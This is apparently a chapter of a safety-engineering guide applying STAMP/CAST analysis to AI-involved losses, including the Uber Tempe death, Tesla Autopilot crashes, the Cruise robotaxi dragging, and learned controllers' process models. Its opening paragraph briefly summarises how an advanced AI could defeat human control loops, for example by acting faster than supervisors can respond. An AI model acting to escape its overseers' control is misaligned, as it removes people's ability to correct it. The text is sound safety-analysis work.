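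Barrett and colleagues use STAMP to organise the many meanings of "loss of control" over AI. In their account, people lose control when a system operates outside its safety constraints. For each part of the control loop, they list ways an advanced AI in the controlled process could defeat it. For example, an AI may act so much faster than its human supervisor that a correct command arrives too late. They also argue that drawing the structure can help designers recognise that a planned system would be uncontrollable and that nobody should build it.

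An investigator could use their list as a set of prompts, but only for incidents during operation in which a human controller supervised a process containing AI. The list leaves out AI systems that act as controllers or advisers, and interactions among several agents, which a later section covers.

The diagrams also depend on who draws them and what they can find out. In the study by Rismani and colleagues, one author carried out all three analyses and the others reviewed them. For the insulin system, that author met researchers monthly for eight months, but the sepsis analysis relied mainly on one preliminary meeting and a published paper. Rismani and colleagues also acknowledge that a diagram of control and feedback captures joint decisions and social influence poorly. They recommend having several analysts work on the same system and compare results.

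None of these three studies compared its diagrams with a later incident, so they show that analysts can draw such structures for AI, but not how well the structures predict real losses. The closest evidence Mylius cites is from a Google pilot on the reliability of its services. The pilot used STPA and found defects, and catching them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

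### Common drawing errors

Leveson and Thomas give a checklist for reviewing a control structure. The table adapts it to AI systems and adds three errors that follow from the cases above: copying a data diagram, drawing the AI as a single box, and treating the model's role as fixed.

| Error | How it shows | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a data diagram | The boxes are servers and databases, with hardly any people | Name each box by its role in control |
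| Vague labels | Arrows read "command" or "status", so nobody can say when they would be unsafe | Write "approve release" or "false-alarm rate" |
| One box for the AI | The model, its filters and its permissions cannot be told apart | Split the box wherever separate decisions occur |
| Fixed role for the model | An optional alert and a mandatory one have the same arrow | Draw the role as staff experienced it |
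| Responsibility without means | A controller has a duty but no control action that could fulfil it | Look for the missing action or authority |
| Process without a controller | No control arrow reaches a box at the bottom | Find out who was meant to control it |
| Missing feedback | A controller has no arrow that would keep its process model up to date | Look for reports, alarms or logs |

For the last three, the fault may be in the system rather than the drawing. In Mylius's scenario, the company never built any feedback to confirm the memory reset, so an analyst who added the arrow to tidy the diagram would hide the missing feedback. The investigator should add an arrow only after finding evidence that the control or feedback existed, and otherwise mark the gap.

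## Explaining each controller's part: the Uber test-car death in Tempe

In the third step, investigators take the controllers in the diagram one at a time, starting at the bottom, and write down four things about each:

1. its responsibilities, meaning the safety constraints it had to enforce
2. its role in the loss, including any unsafe control actions
3. the flaws in its process model and in the feedback it received
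4. the context that made its actions seem reasonable, such as instructions, workload, past experience and pressure from above

Without the process models and the context, the result is only a list of mistakes.

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first pedestrian death involving an autonomous vehicle (Macrae, 2022, *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, did not use CAST, so the analysis of each controller below is a reconstruction. It draws mainly on the NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). A published CAST analysis exists, but it had to rely on much less evidence.

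### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own sensors and driving software. The operator, an Uber employee, sat alone in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. At 9:58 p.m. the car was travelling at about 44 mph in the right-hand lane of a dry, lit road. Herzberg was crossing from the left at a point with no crosswalk.

The software first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, by radar. After that it relied on lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Its log contains the following estimates:

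| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
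| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around Herzberg to the right, but by 1.2 seconds she had moved too far across for that to work. The software then held back any emergency braking for one second. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

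### The driving software

The software was responsible for all the driving on a mapped route, including keeping a safe distance from people. It contributed to the death by not braking for a person in the car's path and by sounding the alarm too late. The car slowed slightly before the impact, but only because the software had planned a right turn ahead. The software reported no sensor faults, and inspectors found no mechanical defects.

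The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains how the software built its process model. The software gave each object a label, and most labels came with a goal. For example, the goal of a vehicle in a traffic lane was to continue along that lane. The software predicted an object's path from its goal and earlier positions. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary.

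When the software changed an object's label, it stopped using the object's earlier positions. Herzberg had been crossing for more than four seconds by the time the software recognised an emergency, but it treated her as a new object each time it relabelled her. When a label lasted long enough for the software to predict a moving path, it predicted one along a lane, as it would for a car. The right label would have helped only in part, because the software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It had to track a person continuously as a pedestrian to predict that they would cross.

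Investigators could read this process model because the software logged explicit estimates of what each object was and where it would go. They could compare each estimate with Herzberg's real position. The log does not show why the software chose each label. In one passage the NTSB writes that the software never labelled her a pedestrian because she was not at a crosswalk. But according to the agency's own description of the design, crosswalks affected the goals the software assigned to objects, not the labels, so the mislabelling remains unexplained.

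The log also came from Uber. Investigators found that the car's recorded movements matched the data from Volvo's separate recorders, but Volvo's equipment did not record the labels. For the labels, investigators depended on Uber's data and on a playback of the sensor output that Uber supplied.

The control algorithm was also flawed. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which preventing a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. After that, it braked up to those limits only if doing so would prevent the collision. If not, it sounded the alarm and slowed the car gradually rather than braking fully to reduce the severity of the impact.

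A rough calculation suggests that the much-discussed one-second delay was not decisive. Under Uber's limits, braking would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach full strength, and only 1.2 seconds remained. Braking immediately would have slowed the car by about 8 mph. The discarded positions probably mattered more, since an earlier prediction would have left time for gentle braking. According to a press report that Macrae cites, police calculated that Herzberg needed only another 2.1 feet to clear the car, which takes about half a second to walk.

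Software has no workload or motives, so the context entry for it has to cover why engineers wrote these rules.

### The operator

The operator had to watch the road and the software, keep her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. She also had to note unusual events on a tablet. She looked down towards the bottom of the centre console six seconds before the impact and did not look up again until about one second before it.

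The NTSB calculated that the safety driver could have prevented the crash. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before the impact, and a driver who braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped in time. The calculation doesn't explain why she didn't brake soon enough.

The operator told investigators that she had been using the tablet. The tablet's data showed no interaction during the last 19 minutes, and a streaming service's records showed a television programme playing on her account throughout the trip. She had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. On the first lap of the route, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road.

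Her mental model has to be inferred, but she had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, so she probably expected it to cope. The NTSB attributes her distraction to automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less closely when it rarely fails. However, Macrae cites a press report that Uber's software was disengaging every one to three miles in the weeks before the crash. If that is correct, failures were not rare, which complicates the NTSB's explanation, although on this trip she had not had to intervene for 19 minutes.

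She also received very little feedback. The software gave no alert when it began suppressing braking, so the first alarm came when she had 0.2 seconds to react. Volvo's own collision warning, which was switched off, would have sounded 2.5 seconds before the impact, according to a simulation by Volvo.

The context entry is harder to write, because Uber prohibited phone use and had covered the rule in training. A CAST analyst should ask why the rule had so little effect, which does not require calling the operator's conduct acceptable. Uber had a camera facing her, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed hers. She had never been in trouble at work and had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. Until that autumn, a colleague would have been sitting beside her.

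Uber also knew that some operators used their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 of them, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Supervisors usually checked recordings only after someone reported a problem, so the true number could have been much higher.

### Uber's engineers

The engineers were responsible for making the software safe enough to test among the public. They wrote its rules on labels, goals and braking, and decided what it would do about the safety equipment already in the car.

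Volvo had fitted the XC90 with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both of which could detect pedestrians. Uber's design switched them off whenever its own software was driving, and Volvo had given Uber the access to do this. The companies told the NTSB that the systems were switched off because the Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brakes had no rule for choosing between competing commands. Uber separately suppressed its own software's braking because false alarms could cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres.

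Each decision solved a real technical problem, but together they left the test car with weaker emergency braking, in some respects, than an ordinary XC90. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph before impact in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, and the car was travelling at about 43 mph, the upper limit for Volvo's pedestrian braking, or slightly faster. But when Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course, a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The Volvo system would therefore probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

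The engineers' process model included the assumption that another controller, the operator, would be attentive and step in. It also left out people crossing away from crosswalks, although others at Uber knew about them. Operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and Uber's training course used motorised dummies to prepare them for this hazard, which the software was not designed to account for. Macrae describes weak communication between operators and developers, which may explain why the information did not lead to a design change.

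Macrae also describes pressures that the NTSB did not examine. In November 2017, Uber reportedly set a target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride, and removed some emergency braking a few days later. Staff reportedly justified the removal as a safety measure that would avoid surprising other road users. The self-driving unit's leaders were also preparing a test ride for a new chief executive who was said to be considering closing the unit. These pressures would help explain why engineers worried so much about false alarms. The details come from press reports, so a CAST analyst should record them as reported, not established.

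After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency, worked with Volvo on a rule for competing brake commands, and stopped suppressing braking. It also made the software keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed. Uber then ran the crash data through the new software, which began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. These changes show that the technical obstacles could be overcome, but not how difficult they looked to the engineers in 2017.

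### Uber's managers

Managers were responsible for assessing the risks of road testing and supervising the operators. The self-driving unit had more than 1,000 staff but no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations covered that role but had no experience in safety management.

In September and October 2017, managers reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. The second person's job was to record events on a laptop, and managers reasoned that a new tablet made this easy enough for the driver to do alone. Uber could then put more cars on the road. This process model was flawed because it treated the second person only as a note-taker. That person also watched the road, and their presence would have made it awkward for the driver to watch television.

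Managers received mostly reassuring feedback. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The company's records listed 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the Uber car. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, applied the term "automation complacency" to the operator and also to the company's decision to drop the second person.

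More worrying information was slow to circulate. Macrae cites a press report that several serious near misses went unreviewed for days. A few days before the crash, a manager reportedly warned that the cars were having more incidents than staff could analyse and recommended driving them no more than necessary. Operators and other staff had no authority to stop testing over a safety concern.

### Arizona, the federal regulator and the city

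Arizona was responsible for how vehicles operate on its roads. A 2015 order by the governor required only that someone be able to direct a self-driving vehicle if necessary. A second order, issued 17 days before the crash, required developers to submit a written statement if they tested cars with nobody inside. Uber had an operator in every car, so it submitted nothing. In effect, the state treated a test car with a person in it as an ordinary car, and had no way to learn whether that person was paying attention. Arizona could have required more. California already issued permits for such tests and required operators to have special training.

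The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets federal vehicle standards. It had none for automated driving or for automatic emergency braking, so Uber broke no federal standard by switching off Volvo's system. The agency invited developers to submit safety assessments of their own work, but it did not require or evaluate them. By the time of the final report, 16 companies had submitted assessments, while 62 had permits to test in California. Landsberg wrote that NHTSA wanted to advance the technology without holding back innovation.

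The usual division of work also made the gap easier to miss. The federal government regulates vehicles and states regulate drivers, but in Uber's car the software drove and a person supervised it, so each regulator could reasonably see part of the problem as the other's.

The city of Tempe controlled the road's layout. The central reservation had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, along with signs telling pedestrians to use the crosswalk. After the crash, the city replaced the bricks with rocks and added signs so that the warning was visible from both sides. The NTSB concluded that Herzberg possibly crossed because methamphetamine had affected her perception and judgement. A CAST analyst would also ask whether the bricks made people more likely to cross there.

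### The published CAST analysis

*Models and Methods for Collision Analysis* (Stanton, 2019) includes a CAST analysis of the crash, published eight months before the final report. Stanton, a human factors researcher at the University of Southampton, wrote it for the RAC Foundation, a British motoring research charity, as one of eight analyses to compare methods. He used the short preliminary report and press coverage, and warned that the details might change.

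The analysis consists of a diagram and a short explanation. It runs from international bodies and Volvo at the top, through governments, industry associations and Uber, to the car and the road. Stanton classifies the control flaws at each level, listing the lack of regulations for testing automated vehicles, for example, as a missing control action. Much of the analysis agrees with the final report, including the points about weak regulation, the misleading footpath and the lack of a timely warning to the operator. The table lists the main points that the final report changes or adds, including some background facts that Stanton gives elsewhere in the same publication.

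| Subject | Stanton's account, March 2019 | Final report, November 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | Uber's software called for Volvo's braking, which engineers had disabled | Volvo's braking was off, and Uber's software separately suppressed its own |
| Reason for disabling Volvo's system | To avoid an erratic ride | Radar interference and competing brake commands |
| Lighting | The street was unlit | Street lights made the crossing visible |
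| Industry guidance | The engineering body SAE had no standards for road tests | SAE had issued guidelines in 2015, including on operator training and oversight |
| Uber's organisation | Poor training and procedures | Also the loss of the second crew member, unwatched recordings and no safety manager |

The difference over braking affects what an investigator would recommend. The final report shows that Uber had to change how its own software tracked people and responded to emergencies, so switching the disabled Volvo system back on would not have been enough.

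Missing or unused feedback was at least as important as missing control in the Tempe crash. The software discarded its record of Herzberg's movements, the operator got no warning when braking was suspended, managers did not watch the recordings, and Arizona received no information about the tests. This later evidence does not support Stanton's conclusion that the failures had to do "mainly with control rather than feedback".

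The analysis also does little to explain why people acted as they did, which is the main purpose of the third step. Stanton suggests why Herzberg may have crossed where she did, but does not describe what the operator or the managers believed. One entry relies on hindsight, listing as a control failure that police did not detect and arrest Herzberg for being under the influence of drugs. Investigators could not establish what she had been doing in the hours before the crash, so there is no evidence that police had a chance to act.

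### The official probable cause and Macrae's study

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software because her phone distracted her. It named Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight.

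This statement rests on much the same evidence as the reconstruction, but it ranks the factors. The person closest to the crash comes first, and the software's design appears only indirectly, under risk assessment. NHTSA is not mentioned, although its failings take up several pages of the report. A reader of only the first sentence might conclude that Uber needed stricter rules on phones. The NTSB did not, since it addressed all its recommendations to organisations. A CAST analysis has no primary cause, so it avoids this problem, but it also gives less guidance on which factor mattered most.

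Macrae's study, a systems analysis but not a CAST, organises the case in a third way. Macrae coded 48 public documents and sorted the weaknesses into five groups: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (concerning what people knew) and cultural. The missing alert to the operator, for example, is a case of what Macrae calls "invisible automation". These categories make it easier to look for the same weakness in other incidents, such as a medical chatbot's errors, but they are less helpful for deciding who should fix it because they are not organised by controller.

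Macrae's main addition is an account of commercial pressure. Macrae connects Uber's interest in accumulating miles to the decision to use one operator, and its interest in passenger comfort to the suppression of braking. Macrae calls the framework provisional because it comes from one crash. The evidence for both connections comes largely from the press, so a CAST analysis would treat them as leads to follow up in interviews with the managers who made those decisions.

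## Tesla Autopilot and robotaxi crashes

In Tempe, Uber trained and paid the person who supervised the software. When a carmaker sells driver assistance to the public, its customers supervise the software, and a robotaxi may have nobody in the driver's seat. Two fatal Tesla crashes and a serious injury involving a Cruise robotaxi show how these arrangements change the control structure.

There is little published CAST work on these crashes. In the thesis *Safety benefit assessment, vehicle trial safety and crash analysis of automated driving*, Stephanie Alvarez adapted CAST for crashes involving automated driving, adding parts of existing road-crash methods and some new guidance. Alvarez illustrated the resulting method, CASCAD, on the first of the two Tesla crashes. This shows that the method can be applied, but not that other analysts would reach the same findings. *One of the First Fatalities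 of a Self-Driving Car* (Ergin, 2022) is a root cause analysis of the same crash. Nobody appears to have published a CAST analysis of the other two crashes, so the control-structure analyses below are reconstructions from public documents.

### Two controllers in one car

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S hit the side of a truck's trailer at 74 mph near Williston, Florida, and passed underneath it, killing the car's driver. The truck was turning left across the car's lanes, and its driver should have given way. Autopilot, a set of driver-assistance functions, was controlling the Tesla's speed and steering. It is Level 2 on the industry's automation scale of 0 to 5, which means the driver must still watch the road and take over when necessary.

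The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), found no sign that the car had detected the truck. Tesla had designed its collision warning and automatic braking for vehicles ahead in the same lane, not for crossing traffic. The federal regulator, NHTSA, closed its investigation without finding a defect, and none of the companies it contacted had designed automatic braking for crossing traffic either. As in the English chemical reactor, the equipment met its specification, which left avoiding a crossing truck entirely to the driver.

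A diagram of this car needs control loops in both directions between the driver and the software. The driver supervises Autopilot and can override it with the wheel or the pedals. Autopilot also supervises the driver, using warnings as its control actions and torque on the steering wheel as its feedback. Its process model therefore has to include whether the driver is paying attention.

### What steering torque measures

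The weight of a driver's hands on the wheel was enough to register. If the car detected no torque for a set time, it displayed "Hold Steering Wheel", then sounded a chime, then a louder chime, and after a last message slowed to a stop. The driver could restart this sequence as often as he liked by touching the wheel. The NTSB obtained these figures from the car's data for the Williston trip:

| Measure | Value |
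|---|---|
| Length of trip | 41 minutes |
| Time on Autopilot | 37 minutes |
| Hands detected while on Autopilot | 7 times, 25 seconds in total |
| Longest period without hands detected | Nearly 6 minutes |
| "Hold Steering Wheel" message | 7 times |
| First chime | 6 times |
| Second, louder chime | Never |

The driver apparently responded to each message by touching the steering wheel, for less than four seconds on average, and he usually waited for the chime. This satisfied the software's test every time, and he could have done it without looking up. The NTSB called steering-wheel torque a "poor surrogate" for driver engagement because driving is a visual task.

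A second crash supports this conclusion. On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot hit a crash attenuator, a roadside cushion designed to absorb impacts, in Mountain View, California. The attenuator was already damaged and out of use, so a full CAST analysis would also cover whoever was responsible for repairing it. The driver, who died, had been playing a game on a mobile phone. CIEHF, the British professional body for ergonomics, says in *Understanding Misuse of Partially Automated Vehicles*, its critique of the NTSB's report, that the driver's hands were off the wheel for about a third of the time on Autopilot.

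Measured by steering-wheel torque, the Mountain View driver had hands on the wheel for about two-thirds of the time, compared with about 1% at Williston. Neither driver reacted before the crash. A driver can therefore score well on torque without watching the road, though two cases are too few to show how often torque is a misleading sign of attention.

The warnings were also too slow. Above 45 mph, the Williston car gave its first warning after one to five minutes without hands on the wheel. At 74 mph, it travelled more than a mile each minute. The NTSB calculated that the two drivers could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds before the crash. In September 2016, Tesla shortened the wait at these speeds to two or three minutes on roads its software classed as preferred. It also began locking drivers out of automatic steering for up to an hour if they received three warnings. A United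 Nations regulation adopted for Europe set the first warning at 15 seconds, which is still longer than the 10.4 seconds at Williston. A timer like this can discourage drivers from habitually not watching the road, but it will often miss the lapse that leads to a particular crash.

The NTSB recommended that manufacturers find a more effective way to sense a driver's engagement, but did not specify a device. General Motors was already using a camera to track head position. This measures engagement more directly, although CIEHF found no published evidence at the time that head tracking, eye tracking or torque sensing kept drivers attentive on real roads.

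### The missing limit on where drivers could use Autopilot

Tesla wrote in the owner's manual that drivers should use automatic steering only on highways and limited-access roads, which vehicles enter and leave by ramps. Neither road on the Williston trip had limited access, but the driver was able to use Autopilot on both.

The software already had the type of road from map data. It classed the first road, which had two lanes and no central divider, as "non-preferred" and held the car to 5 mph above the speed limit. It classed the second, a four-lane highway with a median, as "preferred" and would have allowed up to 90 mph. So the process model included the type of road, but the control algorithm used it to limit speed, not to decide whether Autopilot should run. The "preferred" class was also looser than the manual's rule, because it included a road where trucks could turn across the car's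 path.

The NTSB recommended that manufacturers restrict these systems to the conditions they were designed for, and that NHTSA develop a way to verify this. Tesla's 2016 update made the timing of warnings depend on the type of road, but drivers could still use Autopilot wherever the lane markings were good enough. NHTSA's 2016 automated-vehicle policy gave performance guidance for Levels 3 to 5 but none specifically for Level 2. This makes some sense if the driver is the safeguard at Level 2, but it meant that neither Tesla nor NHTSA restricted Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for. A CAST team would also need to ask Tesla's engineers why they let drivers decide where to use Autopilot, since the public record contains little about their reasons.

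### What the drivers believed

The Williston driver had bought the car new in 2015 and travelled often for work. The NTSB concluded that he relied too much on the automation and did not understand its limits, and that he either did not know the manual's guidance or did not follow it. Investigators could not establish why he was inattentive. A CAST analyst would compare the manual with the driver's experience of the car. Its ten pages on driver assistance contained 16 warnings, including one to keep hands on the wheel at all times, but he could drive with his hands off it for minutes at a stretch. The manual was also unclear about where drivers could use the automation. One passage allowed "highways and limited-access roads", which could be read to include US Highway 27A, where he crashed.

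Marketing may also have influenced the drivers. According to CIEHF, Tesla advertised that Autopilot could "steer, accelerate and brake automatically within its lane", a description that omits the driver's role. Tesla also told owners, in a note with a software update, that they had to keep control and responsibility. There is no direct evidence of which message either driver absorbed, so the effect of the marketing is plausible but unproven.

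Past success with Autopilot is a stronger candidate explanation. The NTSB concluded in its Mountain View report that the driver's familiarity with the car was not a factor, apparently because the driver knew how to operate it. CIEHF objects that a driver who has only seen Autopilot keep control may come to trust it too much. It also questions the NTSB's finding of "distraction", because the word implies that driving was still the driver's main task. A finding of distraction points to a rule against phones, whereas CIEHF's preferred term, inattention, leads investigators to ask why watching the road had stopped seeming necessary. CIEHF relies on general research about automation, not evidence about this driver's beliefs, so over-trust is a likely explanation but has not been established.

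### Changes to Tesla's control structure since 2017

In 2019, two years after the NTSB made its recommendations, a Tesla on Autopilot left a surface street and hit a parked vehicle, killing a young woman and severely injuring her boyfriend. Marquette Law School's *Yet Another Fatal "Autopilot" Crash* (2026) describes the resulting case, *Benavides v. Tesla*, as the first over a fatal autonomous-driving crash to reach a jury trial. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should not have let drivers activate Autopilot on such a street and did not monitor drivers adequately. The NTSB had identified essentially the same two weaknesses in the Williston crash. The jury held Tesla 33% responsible and awarded $42 million in compensatory and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla has appealed.

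Courts belong in the control structure if their decisions change how a company behaves. After the verdict, Tesla settled several other cases and retired the name Autopilot. Its current Level 2 system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), is designed for all kinds of roads, including residential streets. This largely removes the mismatch between where the system is designed to work and where drivers may use it, but it leaves the driver's attention as the main safeguard on many more roads.

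In 2026, a Tesla Model 3 ran off a residential street at 73 mph and killed Martha Avila inside her house. Local police and NHTSA opened investigations. The car reportedly had driver assistance engaged, but a Tesla vice-president wrote that the driver had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The driver in the *Benavides* case had also been pressing the accelerator.

If Tesla's account is right, the driver gave the unsafe command. A CAST analyst would still ask what the driver was trying to do, and whether the driver knew what the software would stop doing when the pedal was pressed. The driver and the software were both controlling the car, so the design also needs a rule for when either gives a dangerous command. In the *Benavides* crash, the car detected that it was leaving the drivable area but gave no alert and did not brake. An expert witness for the plaintiffs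 testified that she did not know why.

Since June 2021, an NHTSA order, revised in March 2025, has required manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving systems at automation Level 2 or higher (Espeland, 2026, *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*). The NTSB had also asked for the number of miles driven with these systems on, which is needed to calculate a crash rate.

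### How the Cruise robotaxi misread a collision

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. She survived with severe injuries. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its response and the engineering consultancy Exponent to analyse the crash. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from both reports into a safety analysis but does not use CAST. The table gives the main events from the combined timeline.

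| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event | Response of the software |
|---|---|---|
| −4.8 | The Nissan and the pedestrian are on paths that could meet | Predicts both paths but does not consider a collision between them |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her | Loses continuous track of her within a second |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | Does not brake, although braking now would avoid her |
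| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph | Registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stops with her underneath | Starts pulling over 0.05 seconds later |
| 3.8 | A front wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's movement | Begins a gradual stop two seconds later |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest | Has still not identified a person under the car |

Exponent found no hardware or software failure. According to Carrier Management (2024), it found that the car had wrongly determined the woman's location, which part of the car had hit her, and the car's own location. Because of these errors, the car continued moving instead of making an emergency stop. In CAST terms, the process model was wrong and led the control algorithm to choose the wrong response. Her legs were in a side camera's view throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them.

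Pulling over was meant to achieve what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that reduces the risk of a further crash. Koopman argues for changing the rule so that, after a collision, a car does not move until the position of every vulnerable person is clear, including anyone underneath it, and waits briefly for remote staff. Better sensing might have prevented this mistake, but Koopman's recommendation is stronger because it does not depend on the software interpreting every unusual collision correctly. Cruise staff had called tracking a pedestrian through such an impact "unrealistic", which is a reason not to rely on it.

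The rule has a drawback, because a stationary robotaxi blocks the road. The city had repeatedly complained about Cruise cars obstructing traffic and emergency crews, and Koopman suggests this criticism could have led engineers to favour moving the car quickly. This is conjecture, because both commissioned reports excluded safety engineering practices. A CAST team would need to interview the engineers who wrote the pull-over rule and ask how they weighed the two dangers.

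Koopman also argues that Cruise removed its in-car safety drivers too early. The Tesla crashes are a reason to doubt that a safety driver would have prevented the first impact, but a driver would have felt the collision and would probably have stopped the car from dragging the pedestrian.

### Remote staff without a timely control action

No one at Cruise continuously supervised the car remotely. Its remote assistance staff, contractors in Arizona, connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already pulling over. No person could have acted in the 0.05 seconds between the car's stop and its next movement. A diagram showing the remote staff as a control on the car would be misleading unless it also showed when they could intervene.

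Omnex's *Using STAMP for the Modeling and Control of AV Fleets* (2026), a presentation to MIT's STAMP workshop, proposes modelling remote operators' camera views as a separate feedback channel. Leveson's concept of feedback already covers anything a controller learns about the process, so the proposal changes the notation more than the theory. Showing the channel separately would help here, because the remote staff saw more than they passed on. In later interviews, one recalled seeing the pedestrian thrown onto the car's hood and hearing bumps, and another saw the car pulling over. Yet Cruise first classified the crash as minor, based on a description from remote assistance, and took about two hours to upgrade it. Nobody at Cruise or its contractors appears to have called emergency services, but a bystander did.

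Other evidence was slow to reach the people making decisions. Quinn Emanuel's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, gives several examples. A contractor at the scene found blood and skin two to three car lengths from where the car had stopped, but was told to bring in the phone holding the photographs instead of posting them on the usual channel. Staff uploaded them by 2:23 a.m. A full video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but no notification went out until 6:28. An engineer wrote to colleagues at 3:45 that the car had moved forward with the woman underneath. Cruise had a procedure for major incidents, but at least one employee said staff abandoned it because it was "too manually intensive".

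### What Cruise told its regulators

Regulators need accurate feedback to decide whether to suspend a permit. By the morning of 3 October, more than 100 Cruise employees, including senior leaders, had information about the dragging. That day, the company briefed NHTSA and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had issued its permit to operate without safety drivers. According to a report Cruise commissioned, staff played or tried to play the full video at the briefings, but connection problems probably kept officials from seeing all of it clearly. Nobody pointed out the dragging. The staff had planned to let the "video speak for itself" and to answer questions.

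Cruise gave its fullest briefing to city agencies, although the state decided on its permits. San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials saw the whole video and discussed the dragging with the company. NHTSA received a copy of the video within hours, but Koopman notes that Cruise left the dragging out of its written reports to the agency after one day and ten days. A paralegal drafted the first report, and Cruise's deputy general counsel and communications director approved a version of its narrative that omitted the dragging. The DMV, which said it had learned of the dragging from another agency, suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October. Cruise later recalled 950 vehicles, its chief executive resigned, and it cut its workforce by 24%.

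Quinn Emanuel blames poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, among other things. A CAST analyst would then ask what led to these failings. The order in which managers received information helps to explain their behaviour. Within minutes, they had a 14-second video showing that the Nissan had hit the pedestrian first, while early news stories mentioned only the robotaxi. Managers spent the night trying to correct those stories, and most of them received evidence of the dragging after they had settled on their account. This explains the first night better than the following weeks, when leaders knew about the dragging and still did not correct what they had told the press.

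The investigating lawyers found no proof that Cruise had intended to mislead its regulators, but they interviewed no regulators, and their clients were Cruise and GM. Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out in a commentary for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society that the report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about GM's. GM owned about 79% of the business, but the lawyers accepted that Cruise operated largely independently. An outside analyst therefore can't tell whether GM set expansion targets or asked about safety, and should mark that part of the control structure as unknown.

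## What a neural network "believed": the process model of a learned controller

A CAST analyst tries to establish each controller's process model, which is its picture of the world when it acted. Investigators of the Tempe crash could do this for Uber's software because it logged a label and a predicted path for each object. Many neural networks leave no such record, including networks that turn camera images directly into steering commands and language models that choose an agent's next action. A wrong process model in one of these systems may have led to the loss, but investigators can't look it up in a log.

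Saying that a network "believed" something is shorthand. It means the network's actions depended on an internal estimate of the situation, whether or not that estimate was right.

### Why the picture is hard to recover

Safety engineers often write a controller's process model as a list of variables. *A Systematic and Semi-Automatic Safety-Based Test Case Generation Approach* (2016), a paper on deriving software tests from STPA, defines these as the variables that affect whether a control action is safe. For an automatic brake, they would include the nearest object's distance and speed, and whether the brakes are already on. In conventional software, a programmer names each variable and decides where to store it, but in a neural network, any information about the distance may be a pattern across thousands of unlabelled numerical values.

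The designers can't supply the list either, because they never wrote one. They chose training examples or a reward, and training adjusted the network until it scored well. The resulting process model may include things the engineers never considered and omit things they took for granted.

A thermostat stores the temperature separately from the rule that uses it, so an engineer can check each on its own. In a neural network, the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) determine both the network's estimates and how it acts on them. If a car brakes late, the network may have overestimated the distance to a pedestrian, or it may have estimated the distance correctly but let it affect braking too little. The first error calls for better sensing or more varied training examples, and the second calls for a change in what the training rewards.

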